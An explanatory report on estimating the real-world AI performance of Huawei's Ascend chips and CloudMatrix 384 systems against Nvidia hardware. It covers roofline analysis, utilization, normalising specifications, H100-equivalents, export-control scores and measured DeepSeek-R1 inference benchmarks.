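# Estimating the real-world AI performance of Huawei Ascend chips and CloudMatrix systems

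## What Ascend chips and CloudMatrix systems are, and how AI performance is measured

Ascend is the Chinese technology company Huawei's line of AI accelerators, chips that do the arithmetic of neural networks far faster than general-purpose processors can. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known accelerators; Huawei calls its own neural processing units (NPUs). HiSilicon, a wholly owned Huawei subsidiary in Shenzhen, designs the Ascend chips, and outside foundries manufacture them. They are China's main domestic alternative to Nvidia's chips. The CloudMatrix 384 system connects 384 of them so that they work almost as a single machine. The specifications give this hardware's theoretical maximum performance. Estimating its performance in practice requires a basic understanding of how the chips are built and a few short formulas.

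### The Ascend line

Huawei's Ascend line began with the Ascend 310 in 2018 and the Ascend 910 in 2019, according to Xu's *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025), a keynote at Huawei's annual conference. The 910B followed in about 2023. The 910C entered mass production in the first quarter of 2025, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025), and combines two 910Bs in one package. A package is the finished chip that a customer buys, and a die is one piece of silicon inside it. In the usual account, the 910B has one compute die and the 910C has two. "Chip" here means the package, so a figure per die needs doubling before it can be compared with a figure per 910C.

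The 2026 generation consists of two chips with the same compute die and different memory. The 950PR came first, and DIGITIMES's *Huawei's Ascend 950PR debuts with nearly 3x H20 performance* (2026) reported its launch together with the Atlas 350, a card that uses it. Xu had scheduled the 950DT, which has the faster memory, for the fourth quarter, and ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) reported that a cluster of 950DTs for foreign customers started work in November. The successor, the Ascend 960, was originally due in late 2027. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reported that Huawei now plans one version for the first quarter of that year and another for the third.

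Chinese developers use Ascend chips largely because US export controls restrict what Nvidia may sell them. Nvidia's Blackwell processors are not directly available in China, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Washington licensed an older chip, the H200, but a US official said a "very small quantity" had been delivered by July (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By November, Nvidia had stopped shipping its licensed chips, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Developers have only partly switched to Ascend. DeepSeek plans to run its models on at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, but The Straits Times lists it among the Chinese labs that still train largely on Nvidia hardware.

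### What is inside an accelerator

*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), written by engineers at Huawei and the cloud company SiliconFlow, gives the fullest description of the 910C, which it calls the "Ascend 910". Each of the chip's two dies has 24 matrix units and 48 vector units. Matrix units multiply blocks of numbers, which is most of the arithmetic in a language model. Vector units handle element-by-element operations, such as normalising a list of values. A chip's advertised peak performance normally counts only the matrix units and applies to only one number format. The 910C supports 16-bit floating point (FP16 and BF16) and 8-bit integers (INT8), and shorter formats give higher peaks.

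The matrix units draw on a small, very fast on-chip memory. A GPU has hardware caches that automatically keep recently used data nearby. On an Ascend chip, the program has to order every transfer itself, with no cache to compensate for poor choices. *SGEMM-cube* (Xue, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports this from work on the 910A, a version of the original 910. Software therefore matters more on Ascend than a specification sheet would suggest.

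A large model does not fit in on-chip memory, so it is stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies next to the compute dies. Thousands of tiny wires connect the two through a shared base layer. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, these short connections carry far more data than connections to ordinary memory on a circuit board could. The 910C's two compute dies share eight HBM stacks. Each compute die also has one set of links to the fast network within a CloudMatrix system and a separate interface to the network between systems.

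CloudMatrix 384 has 384 Ascend 910C chips and 192 general-purpose processors in 16 racks. One fast network connects every chip to every other. Huawei launched the underlying hardware in March 2025 as the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, and TechNode reports that by September 2026 the company had deployed more than 1,000 systems built on the 910C.

Nvidia's NVL72 is a single rack of 72 GPUs that also share one fast network. It has far fewer chips than CloudMatrix 384, but each chip is much more powerful. Nvidia sells it in Blackwell versions (GB200 and GB300) and later ones.

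### The roofline model

A chip can be short of arithmetic or short of data. The roofline model, a standard tool of computer engineering, puts both limits into one line:

**attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of (peak FLOP/s) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)**

FLOP/s means floating-point operations per second. A TFLOP/s is a trillion FLOP/s, and a PFLOP/s is a thousand trillion. Peak figures here are dense, meaning the chip skips no operations. "Operations per byte" is the number of calculations a program performs on each byte it fetches from HBM. If that number is low, the matrix units sit idle while waiting for data, and a higher peak FLOP/s doesn't make the program run faster.

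Dividing a chip's peak compute rate by its memory bandwidth gives the number of operations per byte at which the two limits meet. Xue and colleagues calculate about 213 for the 910A, from 256 TFLOP/s in FP16 and 1.2 TB/s of bandwidth. For Nvidia's A100, with 312 TFLOP/s and 2.04 TB/s, the figure is about 153. A program must therefore reuse its data roughly 1.4 times as much on the Huawei chip before arithmetic becomes the limit.

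The performance ratio between two accelerators therefore depends on the kind of work. The 910A has 82% of the A100's peak arithmetic speed, but on a task with 100 operations per byte it can reach at most 120 TFLOP/s, which is 59% of the A100's limit of 204.

Real code seldom reaches a chip's theoretical maximum speed. Xue and colleagues wrote a routine that emulates 32-bit matrix multiplication with three 16-bit multiplications, so its maximum on the 910A is a third of the chip's 16-bit peak, or about 85 TFLOP/s. After careful tuning, it reached 65.3 TFLOP/s, or 77% of that maximum. Large matrix multiplications are about the most favourable work for an accelerator, while running a whole model also involves communication between chips and many smaller steps.

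### Why prefill and decode strain different parts

Running a language model has two stages. In prefill, the system reads the prompt, and in decode, it generates the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Both stages use the same parameters (the learned numbers that make up the model) but reuse them very differently.

In a model that stores each parameter in two bytes, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so two bytes fetched from memory yield two operations for each token. The number of operations per byte therefore roughly equals the number of tokens the chip processes together. Processing a 4,000-token prompt involves about 4,000 operations per byte, far above the 910A's break-even point of 213, so the chip's arithmetic speed is the limit. Decoding for a single user involves about one operation per byte, and the 910A can then reach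 at most 1.2 TFLOP/s, less than 0.5% of its peak.

Operators improve on this by decoding for many users at once, so that one fetch of the parameters serves them all. Two things limit the gain. First, each conversation has its own key-value cache, a record of earlier tokens that the chip must reread for every new token and cannot share between users. Second, most large models are now mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, which use only a few of their parts, called experts, for each token. DeepSeek-R1 sends each token to 8 of 256 experts per layer, Zuo and colleagues note, so an average expert receives one token in 32. A group of chips must process about 6,800 tokens at the same time to give each expert 213. Two 4,000-token prompts are enough in prefill, but decode requires 6,800 simultaneous conversations, all with users who want quick replies. Memory bandwidth therefore usually remains the limit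 in decode.

Huawei has built its current product line around this difference. Xu presented the 950PR as the chip for prefill and the 950DT as the chip for decode and training. Both have a peak of 1 PFLOP/s in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, but Epoch AI lists 1.6 TB/s of bandwidth for the 950PR and 4 TB/s for the 950DT. On a decode task with 100 operations per byte, the roofline limit is therefore 160 TFLOP/s for the 950PR and 400 TFLOP/s for the 950DT.

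### Utilization and the cost of training

The usual measure of how much of the peak a model really gets is model FLOPs utilization (MFU):

**MFU = (operations the model requires per token × tokens per second) ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip)**

The numerator counts only the calculations that the model itself requires. Training programs often recompute intermediate results to save memory, which keeps the chip busy but doesn't raise its MFU. The denominator must be the chip's peak for the number format the model mainly uses. If a chip's FP8 peak is twice its BF16 peak, dividing a BF16 run's throughput by the FP8 peak gives half the true utilization.

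For the operations per token there is a rule of thumb:

**training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens**

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train a model on one token. The forward pass, which runs the token through the model, takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many operations, or about four. Running a finished model needs only the forward pass, so the number of operations per token is about 2 × active parameters. The rule leaves out the work that grows with the length of the text, so it underestimates the operations needed for very long documents.

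The formula counts only active parameters, the ones a model uses for a given token, which people often overlook. Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE has 718 billion parameters but uses only 39 billion for any one token, according to Zuo and colleagues. Putting the total into the formula would overstate the compute needed to train the model by a factor of about 18.

Suppose a developer trains a model of that size on 10 trillion tokens, using ten CloudMatrix 384 systems, or 3,840 chips. The training requires 6 × 39 billion × 10 trillion operations, about 2.34 × 10²⁴. Xu puts one system's peak at up to 300 PFLOP/s. If that figure refers to dense BF16 arithmetic, the peak is about 780 TFLOP/s per chip and 3,000 PFLOP/s for all ten systems. At that rate, the training would take 780,000 seconds, or about nine days.

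Suppose the developer logs 1,000 tokens per second per chip, a round number chosen for simplicity. Each token requires 6 × 39 billion operations, so each chip does 234 TFLOP/s of useful work, and the MFU is 234 ÷ 780, or 30%. At that rate, the training run would take 30 days instead of nine, or a little over 33 if faults and restarts stop the machines for a tenth of the time.

### The estimation chain

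The same steps, written as a product, give the estimate for any number of chips:

**delivered performance = peak performance × utilization × uptime × number of chips**

In the example, this is 780 TFLOP/s × 0.30 × 0.90 × 3,840, or about 810 PFLOP/s out of a nominal 3,000. Peak performance comes from the specifications. Utilization depends on the task and the software as well as the chip, so the same 910C has different values for training and prefill, and a lower one for decode. Uptime is the share of time the system spends doing useful work. The chip count should include only chips in operation, which may be fewer than the number manufactured. Errors in the four terms multiply, so overestimating each by 20% roughly doubles the result.

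Published totals often account only for each chip's peak performance and the number of chips. Epoch AI converts Huawei's output into "H100-equivalents" by dividing each chip's peak performance by that of Nvidia's H100 and multiplying by the number of chips. It adds that this measure probably overstates the performance Huawei's customers get, because CANN, the software layer for Ascend chips, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA.

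The opposite mistake is to count the same losses twice. A measured throughput, in tokens per second, already reflects utilization. Zuo and colleagues report that each 910C generates 1,943 tokens per second in decode with DeepSeek-R1, and that figure includes the losses from idle matrix units, slow memory and imperfect software. Total output is then this figure multiplied by the number of chips and by uptime. Reducing it first by a typical MFU, or by a further allowance for immature software, would subtract the same losses again. In the training example, that would turn 1,000 tokens per second into 300, and a month's work into more than three months. The uptime adjustment applies to a benchmark that lasts a few minutes, because it contains no downtime. An average over the whole calendar length of a training run already includes downtime and doesn't need the adjustment.

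## Put the specifications on equal terms

Peak performance is the first term in the estimation chain and the easiest to look up, but Huawei and Nvidia state it differently. They favour different number formats, some documents give figures per die and others per package, and the advertised speed of a link may cover one direction or both. The table below compares whole packages, using dense peaks and one-way link bandwidth. Arithmetic throughput is in TFLOP/s, or in trillions of integer operations per second (TOPS) for INT8.

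| Chip | BF16 | 8-bit | FP4 | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Link, one way (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B2 | 376 | 752 (INT8) | none | 64 | 1.8 | – |
| Ascend 910C | about 752 | about 1,504 (INT8) | none | 128 | 3.2 | 0.39 |
| Ascend 950PR | about 500 | 1,000 (FP8) | 2,000 | 128 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Ascend 950DT | about 500 | 1,000 (FP8) | 2,000 | 144 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 624 (INT8) | none | 80 | 2.04 | 0.30 |
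| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 1,979 (FP8) | none | 80 | 3.35 | 0.45 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 296 (FP8) | none | 96 | 4.0 | 0.45 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 4,500 (FP8) | 9,000 | 180 | 8.0 | 0.90 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2,250 | 4,500 (FP8) | 13,500 | 288 | 8.0 | 0.90 |
| Nvidia Rubin | – | – | about 35,000 | 288 | 22 | 1.8 |

"None" means the chip lacks the format, and a dash means the table gives no figure. The 910B2 row comes from *MindVL* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Huawei engineers about training a model on Ascend chips. *SMC-AI* (2026), a physics paper, gives the 910C's memory as 64 GB and 1.6 TB/s for each of its two dies. Most of the figures for the 950s and Rubin are Epoch AI's, and the H20 and B200 rows are Nvidia's published specifications. The BF16 figure for the 950s is an inference. Every other chip with both entries runs BF16 at half its 8-bit rate, so the 950s probably do too.

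Rubin is Nvidia's next generation after Blackwell. Epoch AI lists it for the second half of 2026 and includes it in its estimate of what Nvidia makes this year. Rubin's FP4 figure follows from Epoch AI's projection that Nvidia's lead over the 950 will grow to about 17.5 times.

### Several chips called 910B

The table specifies the 910B2 because the 910B comes in several versions. Chen and colleagues also list a 910B1, with 400 TFLOP/s in BF16. Huang, Xu and colleagues at Tencent (2025) give the 910B2C a peak of 353 TFLOP/s in FP16 in *Towards Efficient Multi-Scale Deformable Attention on NPU*. *Ascend to Science* (Xue, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists 294.9 TFLOP/s for a 910B with 20 matrix units, while *ENEC* (2026) lists 24 units for the 910B2. The slowest version, in the Atlas 800I A2, has 280 TFLOP/s, 32 GB of memory and only 0.8 TB/s of bandwidth, according to *Ascend-SpMM* (2026).

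The fastest of these has 43% more arithmetic throughput than the slowest and more than twice the memory bandwidth. Whether the 910B beats the A100 on arithmetic therefore depends on the version. The 910B1 has 28% more 16-bit throughput than an A100, while the Atlas 800I A2's chip has 10% less. All of them have less memory bandwidth than the 80 GB A100 in the table.

### Number formats

A number format sets how many bits each number uses and how those bits are interpreted. BF16 and FP16 use 16 bits, FP8 uses 8, and FP4 uses 4. All four are floating-point formats, in which some of the bits set the number's scale, so each format can hold both very large and very small values. INT8 also uses 8 bits but holds only whole numbers from −128 to 127. Halving the number of bits typically doubles a chip's peak throughput, and it halves the data the chip must fetch for each parameter.

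Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* lists INT8 but not FP8 for the 910C. The 950PR also supports FP8 and FP4. The 910C and H100 therefore can't be compared at FP8, and the comparison to use instead depends on the job.

INT8 is a reasonable substitute for FP8 in inference, but converting a model to it takes work. INT8 values are evenly spaced, so a single very large number stretches the scale and leaves only a few steps to represent the ordinary ones. Patel and Singh (2026) note in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* that some values inside language models above roughly 6.7 billion parameters are often around a hundred times larger than typical ones. Zuo and colleagues dealt with this on the 910C by spreading out the extreme values before conversion, choosing a separate scale for each token and each channel of weights, and keeping the most sensitive steps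 in BF16 or FP32. Across 16 benchmarks, their INT8 version of DeepSeek-R1 never scored as much as one point below DeepSeek's own service. On that evidence, it is fair to compare the 910C's 1,504 INT8 TOPS with the H100's 1,979 FP8 TFLOP/s, which puts the Huawei chip at 76% of the Nvidia chip's arithmetic throughput.

Developers rarely train large models in INT8, so a 910C normally has to use BF16 for training. If the H100 also uses BF16, the ratio is still 76%. If the training recipe works in FP8 on the H100, the 910C offers 752 TFLOPS against 1,979, or 38%. The 910C also falls further behind when a model can run in FP4, because it has to use INT8 instead. The B300 then has nine times its arithmetic throughput, compared with three times when both chips use eight bits.

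### Sparse peaks, single dies and two-way links

Nvidia's data sheets often give a peak that assumes "2:4" sparsity, meaning that two of every four values are zero and the hardware skips them. For the H100, this raises the FP8 figure from 1,979 to 3,958 TFLOP/s. Models don't have this pattern unless someone has trained or pruned them to have it, so the dense figure is the right one to use. Halving the advertised number usually gives the dense figure, but not for the B300, whose FP4 peak is 18,000 TFLOP/s with sparsity and 13,500 without.

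Confusing dies with packages also produces a factor-of-two error, and even specialists make it. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of training software by researchers at Huawei and Zhejiang University, calls CloudMatrix 384 a "384-die supernode". The system has 384 packages and 768 dies, as the paper's largest experiment, on 384 cards, makes clear. Nvidia announced its Rubin rack in 2025 as the NVL144, after its 144 dies, then renamed it NVL72 in 2026, after its 72 packages.

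Link bandwidth figures also need to be put on the same basis, because some count both directions and others count only one. Nvidia advertises 1.8 TB/s for a Blackwell GPU, which is the sum of 0.9 TB/s out and 0.9 TB/s in. Zuo and colleagues give all their network figures in one direction, and counted that way a 910C has about 0.39 TB/s. Blackwell's links are therefore 2.3 times as fast, not 4.6 times, which is the result of dividing 1.8 by 0.39. For the 950, Huawei advertises 2 TB/s and calls that 2.5 times the 910C's figure. Since 2 TB/s is about 2.5 times the 910C's two-way figure of 0.78 TB/s, it must also count both directions, so the 950 has 1 TB/s each way.

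The effects of these mistakes multiply. By the lowest estimate, one die of a 910C has a BF16 peak of about 353 TFLOP/s, which is 9% of the H100's sparse FP8 peak of 3,958 TFLOP/s. Comparing whole packages, using dense peaks in a format of the same width, puts the 910C at 71% of the H100 or higher.

The table omits power because chip ratings, such as Nvidia's 700 W for the H100 and 1,000 W for the B200, exclude the network, CPUs and cooling. In *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) estimate that the whole CloudMatrix system draws 4.1 times as much power as an NVL72 with the first Blackwell chips. CloudMatrix has 5.3 times as many chips, so it uses about 77% as much power per chip, including each chip's share of the rest of the system. By the same analysis, each 910C has about a third of the performance of a Blackwell GPU.

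### How fast is a 910C?

The table gives only an approximate peak for the 910C because the figure has to be worked out indirectly, and the four ways of doing so give different results.

Patel and colleagues put a CloudMatrix 384 at 300 PFLOP/s of dense BF16, or 781 TFLOP/s for each of its 384 chips. The earlier worked example of training used this figure.

Zuo and colleagues don't state a peak for the Ascend chip, but it can be calculated by dividing their throughput in tokens per second by their figure for tokens per second per TFLOP/s. In prefill, 6,688 ÷ 4.45 gives 1,503 TFLOP/s, and in decode, 1,943 ÷ 1.29 gives 1,506. The model ran in INT8, so this is an 8-bit peak, and the BF16 peak should be half that, or about 752. The same division for the Nvidia chips in their comparison gives about 1,979, the H100's dense FP8 figure, so the comparison uses 8-bit peaks for both companies' chips.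 Two 910B2 dies, at 376 each in Chen and colleagues' table, also total 752.

In Xue and colleagues' 2026 table, the 910C has 378.9 TFLOP/s per die, which makes 758 per chip.

The lowest figure comes from training logs. Sun and colleagues report that a run on 384 cards achieved 67.43 TFLOP/s "per logical die" at an MFU of 19.1%, which implies a peak of 353 TFLOP/s per die. They elsewhere call 353 a "per-chip" peak, but the run had 768 ranks (separate worker processes) on 384 two-die cards, so "chip" must mean a die. A full 910C therefore has a peak of 706 TFLOP/s.

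| Basis | Stated or implied figure | BF16 peak per 910C (TFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 353 per die | 706 |
| Zuo and colleagues | 1,504 TOPS in INT8 | 752 |
| Xue and colleagues, 2026 | 378.9 per die | 758 |
| Patel and colleagues | 300,000 per 384 chips | 781 |

The highest estimate is 11% above the lowest. Differences in core count and clock speed could explain most of this gap. If each matrix unit multiplies two 16 × 16 blocks per clock cycle (8,192 operations), then 24 units at 1.8 GHz give 353.9 TFLOP/s, and 25 units at 1.85 GHz give 378.9, the figure in the 2026 table. Zuo and colleagues count 24 units per die, and Xue and colleagues count 25. The same calculation gives 294.9 for the 20-unit 910B at 1.8 GHz, which also fits. So the estimates may all be right, but for slightly different versions or clock settings of one design.

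The table uses 752 TFLOP/s because it rests on Huawei's own accounting and lies in the middle. The 11% uncertainty in the peak is small beside the others in the estimate, but it causes errors when the peak comes from one source and the utilization from another. An MFU is only usable with the peak from which it was calculated. Sun and colleagues' run delivered about 135 TFLOP/s per 910C, whichever peak is assumed. Multiplying their 19.1% MFU by Patel and colleagues' peak of 781 gives 149, which the machine never achieved.

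### Reducing a chip to one number

Adding up different chips requires a common unit. The H100-equivalent is the usual one:

**H100-equivalents = dense FP8 peak ÷ 1,979 TFLOP/s**

For a chip without FP8, such as the 910C, Epoch AI divides the FP16 peak by the H100's 989 TFLOP/s instead. A 910C counts as 0.76 H100s using the table's figure, and between 0.71 and 0.79 across the range of estimates. Using the highest estimate rather than the lowest adds about 75,000 H100-equivalents for every million 910Cs.

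US export rules have a unit of their own, total processing performance (TPP):

**TPP = dense peak in TFLOP/s or TOPS × number of bits in the format**

If a chip supports several formats, its score is the highest result among them. Multiplying by the number of bits stops a chip from scoring higher just because its maker quotes a shorter format. The 950, for example, scores 8,000 in both FP8 (1,000 × 8) and FP4 (2,000 × 4). Under the rules of October 2023, a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to China, and some chips with lower scores also need one if their performance is high for their chip area. The A100 scores 4,992, just over the threshold, and Nvidia designed the H20, which scores 2,368, to stay under it.

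| Chip | H100-equivalents | Memory bandwidth relative to H100 | TPP | 8-bit operations per byte at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B2 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 6,016 | 418 |
| Ascend 910C | 0.76 | 0.96 | 12,032 | 470 |
| Ascend 950PR | 0.51 | 0.48 | 8,000 | 625 |
| Ascend 950DT | 0.51 | 1.19 | 8,000 | 250 |
| Nvidia A100 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 4,992 | 306 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 15,832 | 591 |
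| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 1.19 | 2,368 | 74 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2.27 | 2.39 | 36,000 | 563 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2.27 | 2.39 | 54,000 | 563 |

Neither unit accounts for memory. The 950PR and 950DT have identical scores, although the 950DT has 2.5 times the memory bandwidth. The H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100 but has 19% more memory bandwidth, so it can be the better chip for generating text. Epoch AI therefore also calculates H100-equivalents based on bandwidth, which are in the third column.

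The two units can also give different results. A B300 equals 2.3 H100s by FP8 but 3.4 by TPP, because its highest TPP comes from FP4, which the H100 lacks. It helps to check which format each published total in "H100-equivalents" is based on before comparing them.

### Which chip suits which work

The last column gives each chip's break-even point in the roofline model. When each parameter takes one byte, each token in a batch adds two operations per byte. The 950DT therefore reaches its arithmetic limit at about 125 tokens per batch, the 910C at 235, the 950PR at 313 and the H20 at only 37.

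In a mixture-of-experts model like DeepSeek-R1, where each expert receives one token in 32 on average, these become roughly 4,000 tokens for a 950DT, 7,500 for a 910C and 10,000 for a 950PR. Prefill easily supplies that many, but in decode a 950PR would spend most of its time waiting for memory, which fits Huawei's use of the 950PR for prefill and the 950DT for decode. The 910C falls between them and can do either, which made it a sensible general-purpose chip when Huawei sold only one.

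The H20, at the other extreme, has so little arithmetic throughput for its memory bandwidth that almost any batch of users saturates its arithmetic units. The same shortage makes it slow at prefill and training. The 950PR has 3.4 times the H20's 8-bit arithmetic throughput but only 40% of its memory bandwidth. DIGITIMES's headline figure of "nearly 3x H20 performance" can therefore only refer to arithmetic, and a decode test limited by memory bandwidth would favour the H20.

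### How far ahead is the B300?

The gap between Huawei's best current chip, the 950DT, and Nvidia's, the B300, also depends on the measure. The B300 has twice the memory and twice the memory bandwidth. Its arithmetic throughput is 4.5 times as high in FP8, and probably in BF16, and 6.75 times as high in FP4. The 950DT has slightly faster links on paper, at 1.0 TB/s against 0.9 TB/s, although Epoch AI points out that Huawei's figure is only the rate at which a chip can send data into a large shared network.

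The roofline shows when each ratio applies. Take a model in FP8:

- At 100 operations per byte, both chips wait for memory. The B300 manages 800 TFLOP/s and the 950DT 400, so the lead is 2.
- At 400, the 950DT has reached its peak of 1,000, while the B300 is still gaining and manages 3,200. The lead is 3.2.
- From 563 upwards, both run at their peaks, and the lead stays at 4.5.

In FP4, the lead stays at a factor of 2 up to 500 operations per byte and reaches its full 6.75 only at about 1,700. A claim that Huawei is "seven times behind" therefore applies to prefill with a model that works in FP4, and "two times behind" applies to decode with few users at a time. Most real services do some prefill and some decode.

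Adjusting for price narrows the gap further. Epoch AI assumes that a B300 costs about $40,000 and a 950DT $20,000, though the 950DT figure is a guess because no authoritative price exists. At those prices, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much FP4 arithmetic per dollar as the 950DT, but the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

Rubin widens the gap again. Its memory bandwidth of 22 TB/s is 5.5 times the 950DT's, and its FP4 throughput of about 35,000 TFLOP/s is 17.5 times as high.

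### Why the newer Ascend has less arithmetic

In the table, the 950 has a third less 8-bit throughput than the 910C (1,000 against 1,504) and probably a third less BF16 throughput, even though it is a year newer. Epoch AI calls the 950 Huawei's most powerful chip, but by its own conversion to H100-equivalents, one 910C equals about one and a half 950s.

The main reason is that the 950 has less silicon. Epoch AI puts the 910C's two compute dies at about 665 mm² each and the 950's at about 400 mm². Huawei probably made the dies 40% smaller so that more of them would work. Peak arithmetic throughput fell by 34%, so the 950 gets about 10% more from each square millimetre, even though some of its area goes to features that don't raise the peak. It supports SIMT, the execution style used by Nvidia's CUDA, in which many small threads run the same instruction on different data. It can also fetch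 memory in pieces of 128 bytes instead of 512, which helps programs whose data is scattered. Such changes may let software use a larger share of the peak on the 950 than on the 910C.

A developer who trains in BF16 and moves from a 910C to a 950DT thus gets a third less arithmetic throughput per chip, but 25% more memory bandwidth and about two and a half times the link speed. For running models, the 950DT has 33% more arithmetic throughput in FP4 than the 910C has in INT8.

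Comparing chips in different formats can exaggerate Huawei's rate of progress. Setting the 950's 2,000 TFLOP/s in FP4 against the 910C's 752 in BF16 suggests that performance grew 2.7-fold in a year, but in 8-bit formats, arithmetic per chip fell by about a third. Huawei also promises to double performance in each of the next two generations, starting from the 950. Growth is slower when measured from the 910C. A 960 with twice the 950's FP8 arithmetic would reach 2,000 TFLOP/s, a third more than the 910C's INT8 peak. If it arrives in early 2027, two years after the 910C entered mass production, arithmetic will have grown by about 15% a year. A 970 with 4,000 TFLOP/s, due in late 2028, would raise the average since the 910C to about 30% a year. Memory bandwidth grows faster on the same roadmap, from 3.2 TB/s in the 910C to 14.4 TB/s in the 970, or nearly 50% a year.

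Huawei has since raised its targets. In September, Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* that the company had brought its roadmap forward by several quarters and that the 960PR version would have twice the expected FP4 performance. If people had expected it to double the 950's FP4 performance, the new target is about 8,000 TFLOP/s. Training performance in BF16 or FP8 may not rise as much. Nvidia's B300, for example, has 50% more FP4 throughput than the B200 but no more FP8 throughput.

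## Estimate inference speed from measured runs

On paper, a 910C has 76% of an H100's arithmetic throughput and 96% of its memory bandwidth. The number of tokens it generates also depends on the model, the software and how fast users want their answers, so an estimate should start from a measured run wherever one exists. The most detailed public run on Ascend is still the one Zuo and colleagues released in June 2025. In December 2026, DeepSeek disclosed figures from its service on the 950DT, which allow a closer comparison with Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

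### The CloudMatrix-Infer study

Zuo and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion per token, on 256 of the 384 chips in a CloudMatrix system. They converted the model to INT8 and served it with their own software, CloudMatrix-Infer. Six groups of 16 chips handled prefill. The other 160 chips handled decode as one group of 320 dies, each holding a single expert. Spreading experts over many chips, called expert parallelism, lets each expert serve tokens from thousands of conversations at once.

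The study uses published Nvidia results for comparison. The H100 figures come from SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. The H800 figures come from DeepSeek's runs of R1. The H800 is a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, with slower links.

| Run with DeepSeek-R1 | Prefill (tokens/s per chip) | Decode (tokens/s per chip) | Conversations per chip in decode | Time per token (ms) |
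|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910C, CloudMatrix-Infer | 5,655 | 1,943 | 96 | 49.4 |
| 910C, ideal load balance | 6,688 | – | – | – |
| H100, SGLang | 6,288 | 2,172 | 128 | 55.6 |
| H100, ideal load balance | 7,417 | – | – | – |
| H800, DeepSeek's test profile | 7,839 | 2,325 | 128 | 50.2 |
| H800, DeepSeek's live service | 4,026 | 1,850 | – | about 50 |

The study's abstract gives a prefill speed of 6,688 tokens/s, the figure most people quote. This is a projection that assumes every expert receives an equal share of the tokens. In the actual run, the tokens were split unevenly and the measured speed was 5,655 tokens/s, or 15% less. An estimate of real capacity should use the measured speed.

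Decode speed depends heavily on the latency target. Throughput per chip is the number of conversations divided by the time per token, so the table's 1,943 tokens/s is 96 ÷ 0.0494 seconds. If users want a token every 30 ms, each chip can handle only 24 conversations and generates 974 tokens/s. At 15 ms, it handles 8 and generates 538 tokens/s. Shorter texts raise throughput because each conversation takes up less memory. With prompts and answers of 1,024 tokens each, a chip handles 128 conversations and generates 2,733 tokens/s, still within 50 ms per token.

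Zuo and colleagues' decode figures also assume that 70% of R1's extra token predictions are right. R1 can predict one token ahead and check the prediction in the next step, which produces two tokens instead of one when the prediction is right. At 70%, a step yields 1.7 tokens on average, so it must have taken about 84 ms (49.4 ms × 1.7). If only half the predictions were right, the same step would yield 1.5 tokens, throughput would fall to about 1,710 tokens/s, and the time per token would rise to 56 ms, which misses the target. SGLang's H100 figure also assumes 70%, so the comparison is fair in this respect, but neither figure may hold for text that is harder to predict.

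In raw decode speed, the 910C reached 84% of the H800 test profile, 89% of the H100 and 105% of DeepSeek's live service. DeepSeek's figure, the only Nvidia result the 910C beat, is an average from a working service, while the 910C's comes from a test. The H100 also ran a larger batch, with a third more conversations per chip, and was slower for each user, at 55.6 ms per token. It would need a smaller batch to meet the 50 ms target, which would lower its throughput and narrow its lead over the 910C. Huawei and its partner SiliconFlow wrote the software, chose the settings and published the results, so the 910C figures are best read as what expert engineers could get from the chip in mid-2025.

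### Tokens per second per TFLOPS

Zuo and colleagues emphasise a different measure, tokens per second divided by the chip's peak 8-bit throughput. That peak is about 1,504 trillion operations per second for the 910C and 1,979 trillion for the Nvidia chips. On this measure the 910C beats the H100 in both prefill (3.76 against 3.18) and decode (1.29 against 1.10). It also beats both H800 results in decode. In prefill, however, the H800 test profile reaches 3.96, which the 910C exceeds only in a projection that assumes ideal load balance (4.45).

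For a single model, this measure is proportional to utilization. R1 needs about 2 × 37 billion operations per token, or 0.074 TFLOP, excluding the work of attending to earlier text. Multiplying the scores by 0.074 gives a utilization of 28% for the 910C and 24% for the H100 in prefill, and 9.5% and 8.1% in decode. Utilization may be high because the software is good or because the chip has little computing capacity to fill.

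Dividing speed by peak arithmetic favors chips that have little arithmetic relative to their memory bandwidth. On a decode task where memory bandwidth limits both chips, the H20 can be 19% faster than an H100, but its speed per unit of peak arithmetic is eight times the H100's because its peak is so much lower. The 910C benefits from the same effect to a lesser degree, since it trails the H100 much further in arithmetic than in bandwidth.

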